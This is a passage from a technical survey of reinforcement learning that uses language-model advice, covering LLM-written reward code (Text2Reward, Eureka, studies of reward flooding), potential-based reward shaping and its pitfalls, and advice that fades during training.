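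It is much clearer why the advice didn't help. In all three runs, the system never marked a subgoal as complete. The completion test looked for phrases such as "pick up" or "unlock the door", but the model had written instructions such as "Move down to reach the wall". The learner therefore received the plan's first subgoal throughout each episode, whatever it did. Du and colleagues had encountered a milder form of this mismatch, when their captioner recorded a collected sapling and the goal said "chop grass". A language model could judge completion by meaning instead of keywords, but that would add a query at every step.

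## Asking a language model to write the reward

In the MiniGrid experiment above, the completion test failed because it compared two pieces of text. A language model can avoid this problem by writing a program that reads the simulator's variables, such as where the agent is and what it is carrying, and computes a reward from them at every step. Researchers call such a program reward code. It can guide the learner much more often than a list of subgoals does, and a person can read it line by line.

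Reward code is also riskier advice than a plan or a recommended action, because training pushes the learner towards whatever earns the most reward. The learner can find out that a useless step in a plan earns nothing, but a mistake in the reward code becomes part of its objective.

### How a bonus can replace the task

Suppose that an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The task pays 1 at the goal and nothing anywhere else, an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. A language model adds a bonus of 0.05 for every step that the agent spends next to the key, which sounds like sensible encouragement to find it. The agent can get there on its sixth step. These are the discounted returns for two ways of behaving, along with the returns if the code paid the same bonus only once:

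| Behaviour | Bonus on every step | Bonus paid once |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 4 steps next to the key, then finish on step 20 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Stay next to the key until time runs out | 4.09 | 0.05 |

With the repeated bonus, loitering earns about four times as much reward as finishing. The size of the bonus matters as well as its form. In this example, finishing becomes the better choice once the bonus falls below about 0.011 per step, but nobody could tell that from the line of code that adds the bonus.

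The learner also can't correct this mistake as earlier advice-taking agents did. Those agents weakened a rule when it brought less reward than they had predicted. The loitering agent predicts a return of about 4 and receives it, so its experience confirms the bad advice. An agent can use experience to correct advice only if that experience includes a reward the advice has not altered. Otherwise, someone has to measure success separately and change the code. Potential-based shaping would remove this particular problem, but language models do not usually write rewards in that form.

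### Text2Reward and the human viewer

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, asked GPT-4 to write reward code for simulated robots and relied on a person to notice when the result was wrong. Their method works as follows:

1. The user describes the goal in a sentence, such as "push the chair to the marked position".
2. The system adds a compact description of the environment, written as Python classes that list the objects, their properties and the available functions. It can also add a worked example, which it finds by searching a library of tested reward code for the most similar instruction.
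3. GPT-4 writes the reward code. The system runs it and returns any error messages to GPT-4 until the code works.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on this reward.
5. The user watches videos of the policy and comments in ordinary language. GPT-4 rewrites the code, and the system trains a new policy.

Running the code catches only the easiest errors, because a program that rewards an agent for loitering produces no error message. Xie and colleagues found that, before any repairs, 87 of 100 programs written without a worked example ran correctly, as did 90 of 100 written with one. The most common fault was using a property that belonged to a different kind of object. Returning the error messages to GPT-4 reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

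The main comparison covered 17 tasks in which a robot manipulates objects. On 13 of them, policies trained on the generated code did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on rewards that experts had written and tuned. The researchers had chosen the training settings to suit the expert rewards, which if anything put the language model at a disadvantage. They also taught two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", six behaviours for which no expert reward existed, including a backflip. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100% over 100 attempts per behaviour. The researchers judged success themselves from the videos.

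The value of a human viewer is clearest in a task called Stack Cube, where the robot has to put cube A on cube B and let go. In one run, the robot stacked the cube but kept hold of it, probably because of how the code assigned rewards. Holding the cube in place earned nearly 3 points per step, one each for reaching it, gripping it and positioning it. A clean release earned 5, but a clumsy one that knocked the cube away earned about 1 at most. The viewer commented that the robot should release the cube after stacking it, and GPT-4 rewrote the code to give 5 points for a stable stack and another 5 once the gripper had let go.

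When the first program was written with the help of a worked example, the success rate in this task rose from zero to almost 100% after two rounds of comments. It rose less when the first program was weaker. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves. Like ordinary users, they looked only at videos and learning curves, but they knew far more about what can go wrong in training.

### Eureka and the search through candidates

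Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the human viewer with a large search. Their system also used GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, general tips on writing rewards, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the environment's variables.
2. It writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
3. The system trains a separate policy on each program that runs.
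4. It scores every policy with a fitness function F, a measure of task success that the researchers supply, and picks the program with the highest score.
5. It shows GPT-4 that program, with a record of how F and each part of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

Each search repeats this for five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per environment, producing up to 400 reward programs for each environment. Testing that many is practical only because the simulator runs many copies of the environment in parallel on graphics processors. Writing 16 programs per round also makes broken code a minor problem. Even if each program had a 70% chance of failing to run, all 16 would fail in only about one round in 300.

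The record of each part of the reward helps GPT-4 make specific changes. For example, if one part stays flat throughout training, the instructions suggest rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. When Ma and colleagues supplied only the values of F, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs also did better than 32 first attempts, so the improvement did not come only from having more programs to choose from.

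Eureka wrote rewards for 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, and these were compared with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% looks slightly too high, because it corresponds to 24 tasks, and the results section describes 24 tasks on which Eureka exceeded or matched the expert reward. The result is still impressive. A Eureka reward also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen for many cycles, which the hand could not learn without first practising simpler movements.

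### Selection without a measure of success

Eureka's search depends on F in every round. A program that rewarded an agent for loitering by the key would produce a policy with a success rate of zero, and the search would drop it. F can even compensate for a bad instruction. One of the official task descriptions says to close an open door, although the task is called DoorOpenInward and its F counts success only when the door ends up open. A program that followed the description would have scored zero.

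For many tasks, F is easy to supply. A designer can often define success (the cabinet door has moved more than a certain distance) without knowing how to guide a robot towards it, and a sparse task reward is already a measure of this kind. But some goals are harder to define. For a simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible, F was the forward distance covered at each step. Ma and colleagues also trained a runner without F, on a reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to human comments. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred this runner, which was a little slower but had a steadier gait, to the one selected using F.

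Without F, the system can still check that the code runs and record each part of the reward, but neither step would expose the loitering agent. The recorded key bonus would rise steadily, as it would if the agent were learning well. A person could spot the problem in a few seconds of video, but nobody is likely to watch 400 policies for every task, so the search has to shrink to a few revisions, as in Text2Reward. A language model could judge the videos instead, but its judgements would need checking too.

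### Flooded rewards and misread interfaces

Text2Reward and Eureka showed that generated reward code can work very well, but they gave less attention to why it fails. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied these failures and proposed treating them as bugs to diagnose and repair. Their main experiments used nine MiniGrid tasks and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote a separate reward program for each of 10 seeds.

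The most damaging fault was reward flooding, in which small repeated bonuses add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. One program for DoorKey-8×8, a task with a key, a door and a goal, gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, an instance of the loitering problem, and finished only about 5% of its episodes.

The other common fault was misreading the environment's interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, and some programs attached the wrong meanings to these numbers. Others relied on information that the environment did not provide. A third fault, bonuses too small to have any effect, was rarer and harder to distinguish from an ordinary failure to learn.

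Wang and colleagues gave each new program a trial run of 500 episodes and accepted it if the learner succeeded in at least 95% of them. Otherwise, the system sent the code back to the language model for repair, along with the success rate, the average reward and any warnings. For example, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about flooding. The model could rewrite the program up to three times. A new learner then trained on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

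In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the first program gave sensible one-time bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The trial learner reached a success rate of 29%. The model then replaced the holding bonus with a reward for new progress across the room, which raised the rate to 67%. The trial learner reached 78% with a third version that had larger bonuses, and the learner trained on the final version reached 99%.

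These are the average success rates over the last 100 episodes of training:

| Task | No shaping | One-shot code | Refined code | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
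| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Refinement produced very large gains on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. But on all three tasks where the unaided learner succeeded in more than a quarter of its episodes (LavaGap, DoorKey-5×5 and FourRooms), one-shot reward code made the average worse, and refinement did not bring it above the unaided result. It seems that extra reward is most useful when the learner would otherwise find almost nothing to learn from, and that a faulty bonus does more harm when the learner can already find the task reward.

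The one-shot results also varied widely around their averages. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation across seeds was 47 percentage points, which means that some programs worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. To find the source of this variation, Wang and colleagues took five of the programs and trained a learner on each with the same five training seeds. They attributed about 96% of the variation to the choice of program, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%, so repeating the training with a bad program would have achieved little. On KeyCorridor the estimate was only about 50%, with an uncertainty range too wide to be much use.

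### How much the refinement contributed

The refined learners had more training in total, counting the trial runs, and their language model had more attempts and more information. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to separate the effects of these advantages. They published results that weaken their own claim, which makes the study unusually informative.

Extra training explains little of the gain. With 4,500 episodes, the most that refinement could use, learners without shaping succeeded in only 4.7% of episodes on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. Extra attempts were not enough either. When the model received the success rate and average reward but no description of common faults, learners using its rewritten code succeeded in 68.6% of episodes on DoorKey-8×8 and only 11.5% on KeyCorridor, which is worse than the one-shot result.

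Success rose when the researchers restored a list of warnings that was the same for every program. The list included advice to avoid bonuses on every step, an explanation of the action numbers, and a caution that small bonuses might have no effect. With this list and the raw results, but no diagnosis of the particular program, success reached 87.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. The full method scored 10 and 16 points higher, but the uncertainty ranges for both differences include zero. Much of the apparent benefit of diagnosis therefore came from general advice that a designer could have written into the first prompt.

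So the researchers gave three language models a complete description of the interface and the warnings from the start. They then compared each first program with its refined version, using the same seeds for both.

| Model | Task | Informed one-shot code | Refined code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
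| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky result for a real effect (the smallest corrected p-value is 0.75). Better prompts also eliminated the misread interfaces. Every first and final program in this experiment used valid action numbers and only documented information.

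Refinement may still help. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, the refined code did better with four seeds and tied with the other six. The test calculates how often a difference this large would appear if the sign of each improvement were random. With only four nonzero differences, it can't give a p-value below 0.125, even before the correction, so the result would not have been significant however large the gains were. The experiment does show that a well-informed first attempt leaves a strong model with less to repair, and that ten seeds are too few to measure any remaining improvement.

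The headline success rate of 86.7% on KeyCorridor also calls for caution, because smaller reruns of the standard procedure, with three or five seeds, gave 71%, 55% and 40%. This instability makes some of the side experiments hard to interpret. For example, removing the warning about flooding raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of false alarms. They may be right, but three seeds are too few to establish it when reruns differ so widely.

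A simpler method did about as well as diagnosis. When Haiku wrote two programs, kept the better one and revised it twice using only the raw results, the final learners reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. The diagnostic method reached 94.6% and 46.5% with the same number of model calls and training episodes. Neither difference is significant. This small version of Eureka's approach started from the fuller prompt, so it doesn't contradict the poor results from raw numbers alone. It suggests that when the prompt describes the common faults, choosing among several programs is a reasonable alternative to diagnosing one.

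Every version of the method needs a test of whether the learner succeeded. Wang and colleagues tried it on two simulated running tasks that have a continuous score but no definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero after every trial, while the average reward was around 2,000. This triggered the warning about flooding each time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On one of the tasks, Hopper, a learner trained with the refined code reached an average return of 525, compared with 882 for a learner that used the environment's ordinary reward for the same number of episodes.

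### Rewards that suit one algorithm or one stage

Human designers also struggle with rewards. Ma and colleagues cite a survey from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were less than ideal. Booth and colleagues were particularly concerned about overfitting. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm learns well may end up with a reward that suits that algorithm better than it suits the task.

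An automated search can overfit in the same way, but faster. Eureka chooses among hundreds of programs according to how well one implementation of PPO learns from them, and Ma and colleagues then evaluated the winner with the same implementation and settings. That comparison was fair to the human rewards, since the settings had been tuned for them, but it doesn't show whether a Eureka reward would help a different algorithm. Wang and colleagues also used only PPO and acknowledge that some of the faults they found may depend on it. Testing the winning reward with a second algorithm would take little compute compared with the search.

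A reward can also suit one stage of training and not another. A bonus for moving a robot's hand towards a handle helps a beginner but may distract a robot that has already learned to reach the handle. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore asked in *RHYVE* when in training a designer can compare candidate rewards reliably. Their protocol starts with a small set of rewards that a person or a language model has already written. At several points in training, it saves the learner and makes one copy for each candidate. Each copy trains briefly on its own reward, and the system scores all the copies with the same measure of task success. Because the copies start out identical, luck earlier in training can't distort the comparison.

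Depending on the results, the designer may use one reward throughout, switch from an early reward to a later one, or decline to switch because no candidate clearly wins. The main test compared three candidate rewards on FrankaCabinet, a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. At checkpoint 500, none of the four trial lengths gave a reliable winner. This makes sense because trials in which the robot rarely gets near the handle reveal little about which reward is better for pulling it. At checkpoint 1,000, the two longest trial lengths, 200 and 400 updates, did.

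Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons between rewards become informative once the learner is competent enough, but their results also depend on the length of the trial. At checkpoint 1,500, trials of 100 updates all favoured one reward and trials of 400 updates all favoured another. At checkpoint 2,000, no trial length met their standard for reliability. The learner's competence probably matters, but a designer who runs only one length of trial could still be confident in the wrong reward.

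The evidence that switching helps is suggestive. Over eight seeds, learners that trained from the start on the reward closest to the task reward averaged a peak success score of 0.215 and a final score of 0.022. Learners that began with 50 epochs on a denser reward averaged 0.389 and 0.163. The difference between the peaks is not statistically significant (p = 0.305). When the first group received extra training equal to the amount used for the comparisons, its peak rose to 0.339, but its final score stayed at 0.019. The early reward may therefore help mainly by letting the learner retain more of what it achieves. An evaluation that records only each run's peak, as Eureka's did, would miss much of this.

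When language models wrote the rewards, the best schedule depended on the set of candidates. The same 50-epoch warm-up raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. The protocol becomes less reliable as the set grows. On FrankaCabinet, it identified the best of three or five candidates every time, but the best of ten only half the time. The comparisons also took more than three times as long with ten candidates as with three. A designer could use the protocol to choose among a few finalists after a search like Eureka's, but not to replace the search. The protocol also needs the same independent measure of success.

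### Rewriting the advice or revising it inside the learner

In early advice-taking systems such as Maclin and Shavlik's network, the learner revised the advice as it trained, without starting again. With reward code, the usual practice is to train a learner, examine the result, rewrite the code and start training again. Trial runs can use up a third of the total episodes in Wang and colleagues' method, which discards the learner from each run, and they acknowledge that this is wasteful. A full set of Eureka searches can train up to 400 policies to produce one reward.

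The older approach takes less computation and is more precise. Each reward the agent receives is evidence about the advice in a particular situation, so training can weaken a rule only where it fails. A language model rewrites the program from a summary of a whole run, often just a success rate and an average reward. The summary doesn't identify which line caused the trouble, so the rewrite may damage a part that was working, as happened in the running tasks.

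However, rewriting can correct mistakes that the learner has no reason to correct. Further training would not have stopped the agent from walking in circles, because its reward code rewarded it for doing so. Rewriting can also introduce an idea that the advice lacked. The viewer of Stack Cube explained in one sentence that the robot should let go, which a learner adjusting the weight of existing rules could have discovered only by chance. And because the revised advice is still readable code, a person can inspect what changed. DECKARD's corrected recipes could be inspected too, although DECKARD could make its corrections without restarting, since they did not change the final goal.

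The two approaches could be combined by rewriting the reward and letting the same learner continue. Wang and colleagues suggest this as future work, and Wu and colleagues have tested reward switches that come close to it. After a switch, however, the learner's estimates of future reward are still based on the old program. An agent that has learned to expect a return of 4 from standing next to the key will still expect it immediately after someone deletes the bonus, and it needs time to learn otherwise. Wu and colleagues tried erasing these estimates at the switch while keeping the policy. In some settings the learner then retained more of its success, but the new estimates were much less stable, and no way of switching was best on every measure.

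## Using advice without changing which behaviour is best

Text2Reward and Eureka do not restrict the form of the reward, so one bad line of code can make loitering the best behaviour. A designer can avoid this by restricting how the advice reaches the learner. Under a suitable restriction, wrong advice still wastes training time, but it does not change which behaviour earns the most reward, and a learner that keeps exploring can eventually find that behaviour.

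Researchers knew long before language models wrote rewards that extra reward can change which behaviour is best. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recalls an experiment, published by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, in which an agent received extra reward while it learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal. The extra reward looked reasonable, but the agent rode in a loop and collected it repeatedly. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of extra reward that gives an agent nothing to gain from such loops.

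### Why the extra reward cancels out

Their method, potential-based shaping, starts from a score Φ(s) for each state, called its potential. A high potential means that the designer or advisor considers the state promising. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, a reward at step t counts γᵗ times its face value, so the shaping adds

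[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After n steps, only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The learner doesn't choose where it starts, so the shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) prove the result this way in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. They also show that the correct Q-value of every action in a state s falls by Φ(s), so the best action in that state remains the best.

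For the loitering agent, suppose that the squares next to the key have a potential of 1, all others have 0, and γ is 0.99. The agent receives 0.99 for arriving next to the key, loses 0.01 for each further step it stays there, and loses 1 when it leaves. It still gets early encouragement to find the key, but it gains nothing by staying.

The formula must include the discount factor, γ. The subgoal shaping that Bhambri and colleagues used omits it, so the guarantee covers their version only when γ is 1. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping is the only kind that is safe without assumptions about the task's rewards and dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

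### A deliberately wrong score

An agent moves along a line of three squares, A, B and the goal G. In A it can go forward to B or stay where it is. In B it can go forward to G, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or go back to A. All other moves earn 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent should always go forward. An advisor wrongly rates A above B, giving A a potential of 5 and B a potential of 0. G also has a potential of 0 because it is the final state.

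| State and action | Task reward | Shaping | Correct Q-value without shaping | Correct Q-value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, forward | 0 | −5.0 | 0.90 | −4.10 |
| A, stay | 0 | −0.5 | 0.81 | −4.19 |
| B, forward | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, back | 0 | +4.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Going back from B earns the agent 4.5 immediately, far more than reaching the goal does. But the agent then loses 5 when it leaves A again, and once its estimates include that loss, going back is worth only 0.81. Going forward remains better by 0.09 in A and by 0.19 in B, the same margins as without the shaping.

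But the learner doesn't start with correct estimates. Suppose it already has the right value for going forward from A, −4.1, but its estimate for staying is still 0. If each update replaces the old estimate, the learner will choose to stay 17 times before that estimate drops below −4.1. Without the shaping, it would compare 0.9 with 0 and go forward at once. A larger error in the potential would delay the learner by more steps, but it would not make staying the better choice.

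### Progress scores from a language model

Hounwanou and colleagues apply this idea by prompting a language model for a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal. They multiply this number by a constant c to get the potential Φ(s, g). They claim that the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong at any state without changing the set of optimal policies, which would let a designer use a language model's judgement without trusting it.

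For a single subgoal that never changes, the claim is correct, provided that the final state has a potential of zero. But a plan normally has several subgoals, and the proposed shaping term is

F = γΦ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) − Φ(sₜ, gₜ)

with the same subgoal gₜ in both potentials. On the next step, the program subtracts Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁). If the subgoal has changed in between, this is not the score that the program added. The objection that follows is original, and it is short enough to check by hand. Adding and subtracting γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁) at every step turns the total shaping over n steps into

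γⁿΦ(sₙ, gₙ) − Φ(s₀, g₀) + the sum over t of γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) − Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁)]

The first two terms are the harmless ones from before. Each bracket in the sum is zero while the subgoal stays the same. When the agent completes a subgoal, the old subgoal should score close to 1 and the new one close to 0, so the bracket is nearly c. The remainder is therefore a bonus for finishing subgoals. It depends on what the learner does, so it can change which policy is best. An accurate scorer makes the bonus larger, so this can happen even when every score is right and only the plan is wrong.

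Consider an agent one step from a goal that pays 1. A wall is also one step away, and the goal is one step from the wall. The plan has two subgoals, to reach the wall and then to reach the goal. (Qwen-2.5 wrote a subgoal of this kind in the MiniGrid experiment.) The first subgoal scores 1 at the wall and 0 elsewhere, the second scores 0 at both the start and the wall, and the final state has a potential of zero. With γ at 0.9 and c at 1, the returns are:

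| Route | Task reward only | Same subgoal in both potentials | Next subgoal in the first potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| By way of the wall | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

With the published term, the agent receives 0.9 for reaching the wall and never loses it later, so the pointless detour becomes optimal, which contradicts the proposition. In this example, the detour is optimal whenever c is above about 0.11.

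Within one plan, the agent can collect each bonus only once, so the problem is much milder than reward flooding. But the algorithm revises the plan at regular intervals and when a subgoal takes too long. Each revision can replace a nearly complete subgoal with one that has barely begun. In principle, an agent could make progress on one subgoal after another, keep all the reward for that progress, and never finish the task.

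The repair is to use the next subgoal in the first potential:

F = γΦ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ, gₜ)

The published algorithm computes the shaped reward before it checks whether the subgoal is complete, when the next subgoal is not yet settled. To restore the cancellation, the program has to compute the reward after the completion check and any revision of the plan, using the updated subgoal in the first potential and the old one in the second. With this repair, the potential drops when the agent completes one subgoal and starts the next, so the agent loses reward at the moment of success. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score would make the potential rise steadily through the plan instead, and the sum would still cancel.

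The published experiments could not have exposed the problem. The numerical check of the proposition uses three states and four sets of potentials, one as large as 20 times the task reward, but no subgoal changes. The training runs had shaping turned off, so the remainder didn't affect their results.

### Final states and scores that vary

The same numerical check shows why the final state matters. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value changes from 0.90 to 0.71. If the final state had a potential of 0, the value would be 0.90 − 1, or −0.10. The difference of 0.81 is γ² times the final state's potential. That potential did no harm because the episode could end in only one place. Suppose instead that an episode can end at a goal, with a reward of 1, or in lava, with a reward of 0, and that a language model mistakenly gives the lava a potential of 2 and the goal 0. With γ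 at 0.9, stepping into the lava gives 1.8 and reaching the goal gives 1. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the goal the better choice again.

Müller and Kudenko point out that the rule also covers episodes that stop at a time limit. Otherwise, an agent next to the key when time runs out would keep the reward for getting there. A program that assigns zero only to successful endings misses this case.

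A language model may return a score of 0.6 on one call and 0.4 on the next for the same prompt, so a state's potential can vary during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this doesn't change which behaviour is best, even if the potentials never settle, as long as the shaping uses the potential each state had when the learner visited it. The program should therefore request a score once, when the agent arrives in a state, and store it. It then uses the stored score as the potential of the new state and, on the following step, as the potential of the old one.

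If the program asks again instead, it adds 0.6 and subtracts 0.4, and the learner keeps part of the difference. Random differences would average out and only make learning noisier. A systematic difference, such as one caused by a longer history in the second prompt, could change which policy is best. Storing scores also saves money, because the repaired term then needs one query per step instead of about two. Hounwanou and colleagues warn that malformed answers can break the guarantee. The program can safely replace a malformed answer with a default score if it uses the same default when adding and when subtracting.

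### Slow learning towards the right goal

Keeping the best behaviour unchanged does not determine how quickly the learner finds it. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-values in each state and leaving the reward unchanged. The potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, and the learner has to unlearn any errors in it.

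Guesses that are too low can be especially harmful. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose Q-values start below their correct values may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal for the first time. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, the number grows only polynomially. A wrongly low score keeps the learner away from the experience that would correct it, much as mistaken prohibitions did in early advice-taking systems.

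Even perfect scores can fail to help if the learner's initial Q-values are unsuitable. Müller and Kudenko trained learners on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state under the best policy as its potential. Every optimal action then earned exactly 0, and every other action earned less. Learners whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. A learner that starts at 1 rates every untried action above those it has tried, so it has to try them all. A learner that starts at −1 may try a poor action, receive a reward only slightly below 0, and keep choosing that action because it still rates the others lower.

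When the potentials are positive, discounting can penalise useful moves. A move earns negative shaping unless it raises the potential by at least Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.005 when γ is 0.99 and the current potential is 0.5. A language model that gives the same rounded score to a whole stretch of corridor would therefore attach a small penalty to each useful step along it.

The size of the potential also matters at the end of the episode. Suppose the agent has completed four subgoals worth 1 each, so the state before the goal has a potential of 4. Reaching a goal with a reward of 1 then gives the agent 1 − 4 = −3. The best policy is unchanged, but an untrained agent is penalised the first time it reaches the goal. When the Q-values start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the inequalities in the paper imply that the potential should stay between zero and the goal reward, which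 means scaling down the scores for a plan with several subgoals.

### When language rewards made learning worse

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, tested whether rewards based on written instructions speed up learning. They used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent can play for a long time without scoring. The instructions came from players on game forums and included steps such as climbing down a ladder and jumping over a skull. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 annotated clips to judge whether the agent's behaviour matched an instruction, and rewarded the agent when it did.

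They suspected that this technique had looked successful in earlier work because it was compared with weak learners. Ordinary PPO never solved the rooms, so almost any help would have looked impressive. They therefore added the language rewards to PPO with random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. They also built simulated reward models, programs that compared the agent's actions with correct routes, so that they could control the kind of mistake. The learning score below is the total number of wins during training divided by the number of episodes. It is higher when the agent succeeds earlier.

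| Learner | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| With the trained language reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |
| With simulated rewards for complete matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| With half rewards for partial matches as well | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| With partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Results with the simulated models suggest why the trained one did so badly. Accurate rewards helped slightly, if at all, while rewards for partial matches hurt a great deal. In one room, the agent had to fetch a key and then leave through a door on the left. When rewards didn't depend on the order of the instructions, it kept walking left to the door without the key, collecting the reward for the last instruction. Skipping intermediate steps in the instructions did no significant harm, so false rewards seem to have been worse than missing advice. This only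 partly fits the results from Crafter, where senseless goals did little damage, perhaps because each one earned a reward only once per episode.

Huang and colleagues describe their language reward as potential-based, but their settings cast doubt on this. To leave the best policy unchanged, potential-based shaping has to subtract reward when the agent leaves a promising state. The program clipped the language reward to between 0 and 1, so it could never be negative. The best policy may therefore have changed in these runs, in which case the agents were pursuing the wrong goal rather than just learning slowly. The study is strong evidence that plausible language rewards can ruin a capable agent's learning, but it doesn't show how much of the damage would remain under true potential-based shaping. The effect also depended on difficulty. In the easiest of the three rooms, agents with language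 rewards learned faster than those without.

### Advice that fades out

Many advisors can't provide a sensible potential for every state, but they can recommend actions. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into a potential that the agent learns during training. They claimed that the best policy would stay the same as long as the potential started at zero.

Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in the argument. When a potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping lowers the actions' Q-values by different amounts, so the learner has to add each action's current potential back before comparing them. The 2015 method added back only the starting value, which was zero. On a two-by-two grid, with an advisor that rewarded every move away from the goal, its learners did not converge to the best policy, even with extra exploration. A corrected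 version did converge, but even with good advice it learned more slowly than an ordinary learner without advice. The correction used the latest potentials but the rewards had used earlier ones, and this mismatch discouraged the actions the advisor recommended.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner keeps its ordinary Q-values, which it learns from the task reward, and separately learns a value A(s, a) that estimates the total future approval from the advisor. When it acts greedily, it chooses the action with the highest

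Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every episode until it reaches 0. After that, the advice has no direct influence on the choice of action. If the learner keeps exploring enough, it converges on the best policy, as an ordinary learner would. Because the advice never alters the reward, the learner, unlike the loitering agent, has an accurate record of rewards that it can use to correct the advice.

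PIES found the best route on the small grid despite the hostile advisor. With good advice, it learned faster than the ordinary learner on a 20-by-20 grid (50 runs) and at balancing a pole on a cart (30 runs).

The researchers tuned the fading speed to the quality of the advice, so their comparison of good and bad advice is more favourable than a user could expect. On the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes with the bad advisor and about 50 with the good one. Someone who already knew that the advice was bad would not use it. The schedule itself does not adjust to the advice's reliability, and neither does the shrinking penalty μ in the Wisconsin group's soft constraints. If a language model were right about keys and wrong about doors, the two kinds of advice would need different schedules.

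### Hints that the learner can ignore

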